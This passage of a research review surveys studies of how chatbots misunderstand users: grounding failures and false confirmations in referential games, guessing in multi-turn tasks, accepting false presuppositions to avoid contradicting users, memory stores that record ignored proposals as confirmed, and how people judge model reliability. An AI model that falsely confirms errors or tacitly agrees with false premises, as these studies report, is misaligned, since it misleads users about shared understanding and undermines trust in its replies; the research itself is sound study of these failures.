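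The chat logs suggest one reason. In one exchange, GPT-4.1 told a participant where to put a tile, and the participant asked, "is that right?" The model answered that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next tile. Admitting this was helpful, and many chatbots would have said yes. But it could have asked the participant to describe the board, as a person on the telephone would. In another exchange, a participant told the model to rotate a tile by 90 degrees and had to repeat the instruction when the tile came up in the next puzzle.

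The researchers speculate that people stopped asking questions because their questions achieved nothing. Some participants also adapted by using the numbers that the model's software gave the tiles. They wrote "put ID0 on 0,0" instead of describing the tile, even though they then had to remember or look up the numbers.

The study had no human pairs of its own, so typing may account for part of the difference from the earlier experiments, some of which used speech. Each combination of role and view had only ten participants, and another language model, GPT-5.2, classified the messages. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and Poelitz and colleagues say that other models may behave differently.

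### Describing the same baskets four times

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) did include human pairs. (An LVLM is a language model that also accepts images.) In the task, a director sees 12 pictures of baskets in a set order and describes them by typed chat. A matcher has the same pictures mixed with a few others and has to put the right ones in the director's order. The pair does this four times, with the same baskets in a new order each time. The baskets have no obvious names, so the pair must work out how to refer to them.

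The researchers tried every combination of people and GPT-5.2, for a total of 89 pairs.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |

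In the first round, people did about as well following GPT-5.2's descriptions as following another person's. The difference appeared when the pairs had to refer to the same baskets again. Human pairs settled on short names, such as "scary rodent", and reused more than half of the previous round's words. By the fourth round they were over 90% accurate and typed far less. GPT-5.2 kept adding details to its descriptions, even when they had already worked, and sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Accuracy in these pairs fell by 15.3 points per round, which amounts to about 46 points by the fourth. When GPT-5.2 had to match baskets to descriptions, its pairs were already behind in the first round and typed more than any others.

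One of the printed dialogues shows how an error got past a careful person. The target was a bucket-shaped basket that closely resembled another one. In the first two rounds, the human matcher asked about the band below the rim, the colour of the body and whether there was a zigzag, and chose correctly. In the third round, GPT-5.2 described an entirely different basket with a cat's face on its lid, and the matcher placed it and typed "done". The description was clear and fitted a real basket, so the matcher had no cue that it was the wrong one. In the fourth round, GPT-5.2 described a basket that the matcher had already placed. This time the matcher noticed and said so, but GPT-5.2 replied "Got it" and said the basket was correct, which caused another error.

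GPT-5.2 used many grounding acts in this experiment because its instructions encouraged it to confirm when necessary. As matcher, it often repeated a whole description back, which Clark and Schaefer rank as the strongest kind of evidence of understanding. But when both partners were models, the matcher sometimes asked for confirmation, received a suitable answer and still placed the wrong basket. Counting confirmations would therefore overstate how well these partners understood each other.

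The people could tell that something was wrong. They rated how well their partner understood them at 4.5 or more out of 5 when the partner was a person. When it was GPT-5.2, the ratings were 2.6 from directors and 3.2 from matchers. However, participants had seen feedback on their results after each round. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice gets no such feedback, so these ratings do not show that users would notice the same failures.

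The researchers had also switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning so that it would answer quickly. They later ran a few pairs of models with reasoning on, and those pairs scored between 91.7% and 100% in the last round, compared with 76.6% without reasoning. Zeng and colleagues point out that accuracy still did not rise steadily from round to round, but pairs that start above 90% have little room to improve, and with at most two runs per setting the results are weak evidence either way. Nobody has repeated the mixed-pair experiment with reasoning on. In a similar experiment by Jones and co-authors, which used abstract shapes instead of baskets, pairs of people and pairs of models both improved with practice, while mixed pairs did poorly even when the researchers told the model to write more like a person.

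### Building on a wrong guess

When a request leaves something out, a model can ask about it or guess. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much guessing lowers performance. They took tasks with complete instructions, such as writing code or solving a mathematics problem, and split each instruction into pieces. Another language model, playing the user, then revealed one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the full instruction at once (a chart in the paper gives 35%).

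The models did nearly as well when they received all the pieces in a single message, so the splitting itself had not made the tasks much harder. The trouble was that they often guessed the missing details in the first few turns, wrote a complete solution and then relied on it too heavily when later messages contradicted it. For example, a user might ask for a program that sorts a list of customers, and the model assumes he wants them sorted by surname. When he mentions two messages later that he needs to see who has ordered most recently, the model adds the order dates to its alphabetical list instead of sorting by date.

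The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. So a user who has had one good conversation can't count on a similar one going well.

The simulated users supplied the next piece of information regardless of what the model had just written. A real person who saw an alphabetical list might well object at once. The 39% figure therefore describes conversations in which the user leaves the model to correct its own mistakes. How closely it matches real use depends on how often people notice the wrong assumption, which is hard when the solution is long or the user can't read code.

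Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept the result but explain it differently. They argue that the models can do the tasks but misjudge what the particular user wants. When a message is ambiguous, a model assumes what most people would mean by it, and a larger model only makes that assumption with more confidence. Their method for closing the gap between the user's intent and the model's reading significantly reduced the drop. If the drop does come mostly from misreading, it should affect users with unusual needs more than those with typical ones.

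### Accepting a false assumption

A misunderstanding can also begin with the user. Someone who asks how old the king of France is assumes that France has a king. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition. A cooperative listener would point out the mistake. If the listener answers "65" instead, the asker is left believing that they both think France has a king.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested how models respond to false presuppositions, using 882 questions in German about the positions of political parties. One asked whether voters resented the AfD, a far-right party, for not favouring permanent border controls within the EU. Llama 3 replied that there were signs many voters had been angry about this, although the AfD did favour such controls. Seven annotators sorted the replies, three per question from each model,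 by whether the reply accepted the false presupposition, rejected it or did neither clearly.

GPT-4o accepted the presupposition in 41.4% of its replies and rejected it in 38.1%. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, accepted 64.1% and rejected 10.4%. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. The researchers also asked directly about each party's position six times. Among the questions for which GPT-4o got all six answers right, it rejected the false presupposition in all three of its replies for 52.7%. For the rest, it accepted the presupposition or gave an unclear answer at least once, although it evidently knew the facts.

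Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models may be imitating politeness, since people also avoid contradicting each other. GPT-4o did answer direct questions more accurately when the correct answer was yes (89.5%) than when it was no (63.6%). The researchers did not ask people the loaded questions, and people might also have failed to challenge some of them. The models are from 2024, but the more recent study of models that leave users' errors uncorrected during routine tasks found much the same gap between the facts models have learned and the facts they use.

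A model that accepts a presupposition without challenging it may have understood exactly what the user asked, so this is not strictly a misreading. But the user wrongly takes the reply as a sign that the model agrees with him, and assumes common ground that they don't have. He has no reason to complain, so a search of chat logs for complaints would miss every such case.

### Rewriting what the user said

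Bensen describes a model misreading him while summarizing what he had said. During a frustrating coding session, he told the model that they would return to a shared framework and unify it some day, but that today he needed to get out of a loop. The model replied, "Got it. That's the right call today." It then set out a plan, and one of the rules was no "later we'll unify". The plan appeared to rule out work that he had only postponed.

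Bensen argues that third-turn repair is harder when the model presents its version as already agreed, because the user then has to reopen a settled question. If nobody does, the altered version can pass into summaries and design documents. But a paraphrase is also one of the best ways to expose a misreading. This one showed the user's own words with their meaning reversed, so a user who read the plan closely could have caught the error, as Bensen did.

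He then showed the exchange to models from ten families in 40 sessions and asked them to assess it. In 16 sessions the model said something was wrong, but in none did it name the reversal without help. He then asked increasingly pointed questions. The models found the two conflicting passages without direct prompting in 11 sessions and with it in 21. In the other eight, they did not fully identify the passages before he gave them the answer.

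This is weak evidence. The exchange came from the author's own work, he alone scored the answers, and he changed the questions during the study. Many of the models took the disputed line as a warning against procrastination, which is a possible reading, and no independent group of people judged whether it was wrong. The case shows that such a reversal can happen and that asking a second model to review the conversation may not reveal it, but it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

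### What an assistant remembers

Many assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations, so a misunderstanding can outlast the chat it began in. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether assistants can distinguish what they suggested from what the user agreed to. In their main example, an assistant offers to decline all sales pitches from now on. One user accepts, and another moves on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it for the first user and check with the second.

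They built 160 scenarios of this kind, placed them in invented histories of 18 conversations each, and tested four models with four memory systems. An assistant scored on a pair of cases only if it acted where the user had accepted the offer and asked where the user had ignored it. An assistant that always acted or always asked would score zero. The best combinations of model and memory system got 23% of the pairs right. Models given the complete history instead of notes got between 3% and 14%, so the notes were not the only problem. In 71% of the errors made with the complete history, the model had the evidence it needed.

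These low scores do not mean that the assistants usually acted without permission. With a memory system called Mem0, the model Qwen3.8-Flash got 13% of the pairs right, but it carried out only 26% of the ignored proposals. Most of its failures must have been of other kinds, such as asking again about something the user had already settled.

The stored notes are more worrying. The researchers also tested two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with their own memory systems. When these assistants kept a proposal that the user had ignored, they stored it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the assistant and the model. A user who never opens the memory can't notice the error until the assistant acts on it, perhaps months later, and by then may not remember the proposal.

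Chen and colleagues added a ledger that recorded who had proposed each arrangement and whether the user had accepted it, along with a check before important actions. The share of correct pairs then rose from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek-Flash and from 13% to 49% for Qwen, both with the complete history.

Real users are less clear than the ones in these invented histories. The same paper found that users in WildChat did not respond to 24.3% of assistants' proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly, for instance by carrying on as if they had agreed. The assistants treated implicit acceptance much like silence. Even a careful human reader would sometimes struggle to tell the two apart.

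### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

The best evidence that these failures matter comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public. Each participant read one of ten medical scenarios and had to say what condition the person might have and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

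When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. The participants had largely failed to get the models' medical knowledge from their conversations. The gap between models and participants was about 60 percentage points for the condition and only about 12 for the course of action, partly because the models themselves were much worse at choosing a course of action than at identifying a condition.

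In the transcripts, participants often left out symptoms that the scenario mentioned, and the models often gave an opinion without asking for them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but usually among several possibilities, and many participants then wrote down a different condition. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

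Only some of these failures are misreadings. A model that is told half the symptoms and gives sensible advice on that half has read the message correctly but missed part of the patient's situation. A doctor would normally ask about the rest, because patients can't be expected to know which symptoms matter. The participants also had no reason to think anything was missing, since the replies were fluent and relevant to what they had typed. Many of these conversations would look successful to anyone who didn't have the right answers to compare them with.

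Bean and his co-authors also had language models play the patients, but these simulated conversations did not predict how badly real people would do. This is a reason to be cautious about other studies that rely on simulated users, including the one by Laban and colleagues. The trial also has limits, because its models date from 2024 and its participants worked from a written description. Someone who is actually ill can report symptoms that no scenario lists, but may also be too frightened or unwell to describe them clearly.

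## Experiments on what people infer about a model from a few of its answers

People who use a chatbot regularly have to decide what to ask it and whether to believe its replies. They can't test it on everything, so they judge it from the few answers they have seen, as they would judge a new colleague. This works fairly well with colleagues, because a person's mistakes tend to cluster. Several experiments have examined how people make this judgement about language models and whether they improve with practice.

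### Choosing what to ask

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this judgement using models from 2023. They call it the human generalization function and write it as *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), which is how likely a person thinks model *f* is to answer question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to another question, *x*′.

These beliefs matter because they affect which questions people bring to a model. A benchmark puts the same questions to every model, whereas a user asks mostly what she expects the model to get right. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's human-deployed performance as

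Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

added up over all questions *x*. Here *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to *x*, and *t* is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The term *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of the user's questions that are *x*, given that she is using model *f*. The sum is therefore the fraction of correct answers among the questions she actually asks.

Their example compares two models, illustrated here with simple numbers. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails at everything else. Its user finds this out and asks it only arithmetic, so it scores 100%. Model B is just as good at arithmetic and can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who has seen it solve a multivariable problem will probably assume that it can do the simpler kind too. If she divides her questions equally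 among the three subjects, model B scores 67%, which is worse than model A even though model B can answer everything that model A can.

Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models of this sort, as long as the better one gets something wrong and the other gets something right. The proof assumes the worst possible user, who asks the better model only a question it gets wrong and the other only a question it gets right, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen in practice.

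Model B can also be the better choice despite its lower score. Suppose the user has 30 questions in each subject. She gets 60 right answers and 30 wrong ones from model B, while with model A she gets 30 right answers and has to find the other 60 elsewhere. Someone who can check the answers in the back of a textbook would prefer model B, but someone calculating the load on a bridge might prefer model A.

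### How one answer changes people's expectations

To find out how people generalize, the researchers asked participants recruited online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks that covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

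When the researchers paired questions at random, seeing the answer to one usually did not change what people expected of the other. They therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's expectations, and used more pairs of that kind as the survey went on. Given one pair that had changed expectations and one that had not, BERT could tell them apart 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that knew only whether the first answer was correct. GPT-4 managed 64% after seeing ten examples. People's expectations thus follow a regular pattern, though GPT-4 was not very good at predicting it.

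Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted that the average chance of a revised belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one, which matches a tendency in the survey itself. The difficulty of the question also seemed to matter. In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colour was unlikely to change expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. One participant explained a revised estimate with "The LLM had a problem with an easy question." People reason about each other in the same way, and the keystone sets of the potemkin study, on which Vafa also worked, depend on that reasoning being sound.

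Such inferences were not always correct for Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. When it correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, participants became more confident that it would solve another problem with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality, but failed to identify which of two people had done something clearly wrong, the one who had stabbed someone or the one who had taken away his son's games as a punishment.

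In a smaller test, the researchers compared expectations about models with expectations about people, using school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. The participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which. They predicted people's further answers better than models'. Prejudice about machines cannot explain the difference, because the participants could not tell the two apart. The difference must come from the pattern of right and wrong answers. However, only 15 people supplied the human answers, and the test covered two subjects.

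### Whether better models mislead people more

The study is best known for its finding that more capable models can serve cautious users worse. To test this, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's actual answers. The score for a single question is

*y* · *b* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *b* is the person's belief that it would be right. The number α sets how much the wrong answers count. It corresponds to a trust threshold of α/(1 + α), the confidence a user would need before relying on the model. When α is 1 the threshold is 50%, and when α is 99 the threshold is 99%. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the eight models.

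| Trust threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models after seeing a short interaction.

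The differences at 99% are very small, though. At that threshold a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is close to people's average doubt, 1 − *b*, about the answers the model got wrong. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 mean that, on average, people gave the wrong answers of both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right. The researchers used 500 pairs of questions, and GPT-4 probably got only a minority wrong, so a gap of this size could be due to chance.

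GPT-4's lead at 50% may not mean much either. If people gave every answer from every model a 62% chance of being right, a model that was right 79% of the time would score 0.57 and one that was right 36% of the time would score 0.47, almost exactly the scores of GPT-4 and Alpaca. These accuracies are assumed, but the example shows that a model can score higher by being right more often, even if people have no idea which questions it will fail.

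The researchers also did not observe anyone using these eight models. They used BERT to estimate people's beliefs, and they averaged over all the question pairs, including those on which a user who required 99% confidence would never have relied on the model. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 misled cautious users more than smaller models did, but it is better evidence that GPT-4's greater ability did not make its mistakes easier to foresee.

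### Expecting a model to find hard what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, measured people's beliefs directly. They suspected that people judge how hard a question is for an AI system by how hard it is for a person, which they call human projection. They collected 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test, from fourth grade to the end of high school, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong.

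The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for people. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so that difficulty did not predict its mistakes. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, by contrast, models did worse on questions that people find harder. Dreyfuss and Raux asked one model each question only once, in one subject, and they warn against generalizing the result to AI as a whole. But a model whose mistakes are unrelated to human difficulty makes it easy to test whether people expect them to be related.

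People expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that more people failed. The researchers had 911 people solve ten of the problems and estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving each, with a bonus for accuracy. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person. On average, people gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. They were too optimistic about the easy problems and too pessimistic about the hard ones. Their estimates for ChatGPT fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, half as steeply as the estimates for a randomly chosen person.

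Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one more problem, and revised their estimate for a hard problem. In the researchers' regression, a success on a hard problem raised estimates about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Neither adjustment was justified for this version of ChatGPT.

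Adjusting for difficulty makes more sense with most other models, but certainty doesn't, and 43% of all the estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%.

### A chatbot that answers the wrong question

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied how people react to misreadings by a real chatbot, Dewey, on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares each user's question with a collection of prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest match. People have checked all the answers, so a typical mistake is a sound answer to a question the user did not ask.

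Some of these misreadings are less like human mistakes than others. When a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to put the seat in the car doesn't help, but a person might conceivably misunderstand the question that way. Few people would respond with advice on the best brand of baby food, which is also no help. If parents judge Dewey as they would judge a person, the baby food answer should put them off more.

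To test this, the researchers searched about 2,200 conversations for pairs in which two users had asked the same thing in different words and Dewey had misunderstood both. Parents then rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to make the same mistake. The researchers kept five pairs in which the two answers were equally useless but one misreading was much more understandable. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful conversations with Dewey, followed by two misreadings. About half saw understandable misreadings, and the rest saw odd ones.

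Both groups lost confidence in Dewey, but the odd misreadings reduced people's estimates of its accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a list of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of those who had seen understandable misreadings and 39% of those who had seen odd ones. Dreyfuss and Raux had predicted the direction of this difference in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record plans for their experiments. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the people shown understandable misreadings used Dewey, compared with 1.3% of those shown odd ones. These are only about 15 and 6 people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

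Whether the parents were wrong to react this way is debatable. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey was highly accurate overall and that its measure of similarity between texts differs from a person's, so an odd mistake doesn't necessarily mean that it works badly. But the parents had seen only five conversations, and someone who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food could reasonably suspect that the chatbot is poor. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call human projection a bias, because a user who knows little about a system may have no better guide than how a person would perform.

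The result also means that people forgive an understandable misreading more easily than a baffling one, even when the answer is just as useless. A chatbot whose mistakes look more human could therefore keep its users' trust without making fewer mistakes.

### Expecting a model to choose as people do

People also project their own preferences onto AI models. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 Americans make nine economic decisions, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger or bet on a gamble. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, if a user asked it to make these decisions for them. They earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice.

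In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to expect the chatbot to choose what they had chosen themselves. He and colleagues describe both tendencies with one formula:

expected choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + *r* × (model's choice − average human choice)

A person with correct beliefs has ρ = 0 and *r* = 1. A higher ρ means that she projects more of her own taste onto the model, and a lower *r* means that she underestimates how far the model differs from people in general. As an invented example, suppose she would give away 10 tokens, the average person 30 and the model 50. If ρ is 0.3 and *r* is 0.25, she expects the model to give away 3 + 21 + 5 = 29 tokens, which is 21 too few.

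People who underestimate a model's differences may do worse when developers improve it. Suppose someone's quick guess is typically 10 tokens from the best choice, and she has no time to work out a better one. She also thinks the model's error is half its real size. If the model is 21 tokens off, she believes it is 10.5 off and uses her own guess. If a new version is 19 tokens off, she believes it is 9.5 off and uses its choice, so she ends up 19 tokens from the best choice instead of 10. Similarly, the user in the calculus example does worse with the better model because its improvement leads her to trust it in the wrong place.

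When the researchers asked 300 other people to predict the choices of fellow participants, these people projected their own choices about as strongly, but their predictions were much more accurate because a guess based on human behaviour is close to the human average. However, the experiment tests beliefs about a model's preferences, not about where it makes mistakes. GPT-4o also had to answer immediately without reasoning, a restriction many people would not have in mind when predicting a chatbot's choices.

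### Whether people learn a model's pattern

He and colleagues found no evidence that participants who reported more experience with AI predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately or projected their own choices onto it less. But participants got no feedback during the experiment, and regular use may not have taught them anything relevant, since few people ask chatbots how much money to give to strangers.

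Dreyfuss and Raux did give people feedback in a separate experiment with the school mathematics problems. Participants assigned each of 60 problems, half easy and half hard, to either a random person or an AI system, then saw whether their choice had solved it. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of both. At the end, participants decided who should attempt ten more problems of each kind. The best decision was to give people the easy ones and the AI system the hard ones.

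When the researchers presented the system as an assistant named Morgan, 55% of participants made the best decision and 34% used it for everything. When they described it as a "black box", with no name or other human features, 73% made the best decision and 15% used it for everything. This round had only 117 participants. In an earlier round with 309 participants, the researchers also found that fewer people used the black box for everything, but they did not find that more people made the best decision. They suspected that those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so in the second round they labelled each problem as grade-school or high-school level.

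Even with the human-like assistant, more than half the participants learned where the system was worse than people. The others made a mistake that had little effect on the results and was hard to notice. Using the AI system for all 20 final problems would solve about 13.2 of them, compared with 14.4 for the best division between people and the system. Someone who had split the 30 easy problems evenly between the two would have seen people solve about 12 and the system about 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mistakes in everyday use can have worse consequences, but users seldom get such clear feedback.

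Dreyfuss and Raux also use a theoretical model to explain why experience might not help. A person who fully projects human difficulty assumes that a system that beats people on hard problems must also beat them on easy ones, so she uses it for both. If she decides it is worse than people, she stops using it and sees no evidence that could change her mind. In the model, such a person never settles on using AI for only one kind of problem. Many participants did, so most people probably project only partly, or stop projecting once they have seen enough results.

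Researchers need a more careful comparison to separate what people learn about a model's average accuracy from what they learn about its pattern of errors. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had participants estimate the performance of either an AI agent or another person, and then showed them the actual result. In each topic, the AI agents had nearly the same accuracy as the people, such as 89.6% and 90.0% in one of the mathematics conditions. A participant who thought the AI agent was much better or worse therefore couldn't have been reacting to a real difference in accuracy. But an AI agent and a person with the same score can fail on different questions, and a user who learns only the score won't know which answers to check.

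General knowledge about AI may not help people much in predicting where a model will fail. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people in one study did better when they used ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. Boyes (2025), writing about the same study, reports that those with higher AI literacy overestimated more. People in the study judged their own performance with the model's help, so the results don't show that they misjudged where the model would fail.

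Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants with access to GPT-4 did worse on a task beyond its abilities, because they misjudged what it could do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers can make a similar mistake when they use language models in place of human participants. If a model's answers match people's in one experiment, researchers may expect its answers to match in related experiments too, but the first match may only mean that the experiment was in the model's training data.

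What users learn about a model can also go out of date. Someone who had learned from experience that GPT-5 usually answered the car wash question correctly would have been wrong to expect the same of GPT-5.1, and nothing in the new version's replies would have alerted her to the change.

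## Experiments on whether readers notice a wrong or misread answer

Users who can't predict where a chatbot will go wrong can still judge each answer. Possible cues include how sure it sounds, how long it is, whether it gives reasons or links, and whether it fits the request. Researchers test a cue by changing one feature of a reply and counting how often people accept the reply when it is right and when it is wrong. If the change raises both rates equally, people trust the replies more but are no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

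### Confidence and length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person judged 40 answers, most with an explanation from the model. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words.

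The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, the probability it gave to its answer being right, which users normally never see. They scored people and models on two measures. Calibration error shows how far confidence differs from accuracy. To calculate it, the researchers sorted the answers into groups by level of confidence and added up, over all the groups,

(answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence in group − share of right answers in group|

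Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. If a model is right 70% of the time and a user gives every answer a 70% chance of being right, her calibration is perfect, but her ratings don't help her choose which answers to check.

The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their discrimination scores. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they did worse than the models on both measures. The models' discrimination ranged from 0.746 to 0.781. People's ranged from 0.589 to 0.602, which means that, given one right answer and one wrong one, they would have trusted the right one more only about 60% of the time.

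The choice of questions probably made the calibration gap look larger. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the models' confidence varied evenly from low to high, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants didn't know this, and someone who expected a more typical set would have seemed overconfident in the models. The discrimination gap is better evidence, because general optimism about a model doesn't change which of its answers a person trusts more.

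Even a model's own confidence only partly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Withholding the answers it was least sure of could reduce that to 5%, but would also discard more than half of its right answers.

Of the 301 participants, 179 saw replies that varied in how sure the model said it was (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and in whether they included a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. People trusted confident replies more than doubtful ones, and they trusted long explanations more than short ones and short ones more than none. The data were 25 times more likely if long and short explanations had different effects than if they had the same effect. Yet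 people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54, compared with 0.57 for replies without an explanation.

The length of an explanation gave participants no information about whether the answer was correct, because the model chose its answer first and the researchers then had it defend that same answer at greater or lesser length. Steyvers and colleagues think that participants read superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. This may be a habit from conversation, where a person who can talk about a subject at length usually knows something about it. But a model can write a hundred words in support of almost any answer. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences encourages this, since people prefer detailed explanations, and that a model tends to continue with text that supports an answer it has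 already given.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the judgements of answers that sounded unsure when the model's confidence was low and sure when it was high, and both gaps narrowed. Participants could better recognise a doubtful answer, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

### Expressions of doubt

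A few words of doubt can make people much less likely to rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia game reported in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase. Steyvers and colleagues point out that the answers did not come from a real model.

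In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic task. They had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, participants had less confidence in the search engine and agreed with it less often. Participants rarely clicked on its links to sources.

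Agreeing with a model less often is an improvement only if people reject mainly its wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, conclude from this study and similar ones that some ways of expressing uncertainty help people do this and others don't. None of these methods would expose a misreading in which the model has high confidence.

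### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and their co-authors then tested three other cues on 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta gave its answer first and was right half the time. Its replies included an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. ChatGPT had written the explanations, including arguments for the wrong answers. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

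| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no sources, participants agreed with its wrong answers more often than with its right ones. This is largely because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so many participants would have picked the wrong answer anyway. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

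Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. When a reply had both an explanation and sources, agreement with wrong answers rose again to almost 77%. Averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers, participants were correct 44.5% of the time when they saw only the answer and 52.6% when they also saw sources, which was the best result for any version but only slightly better than chance.

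Explanations also made people less curious. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it came with one. An explanation that satisfies users, sound or not, may therefore stop them from using their next message to correct a misunderstanding.

Some people may also wrongly assume that a model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people while they used ChatGPT. Many of them took its explanations as at least a rough account of how it had reached its answers, though three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed. The reasons given in an explanation need not be the reasons why the model produced the answer.

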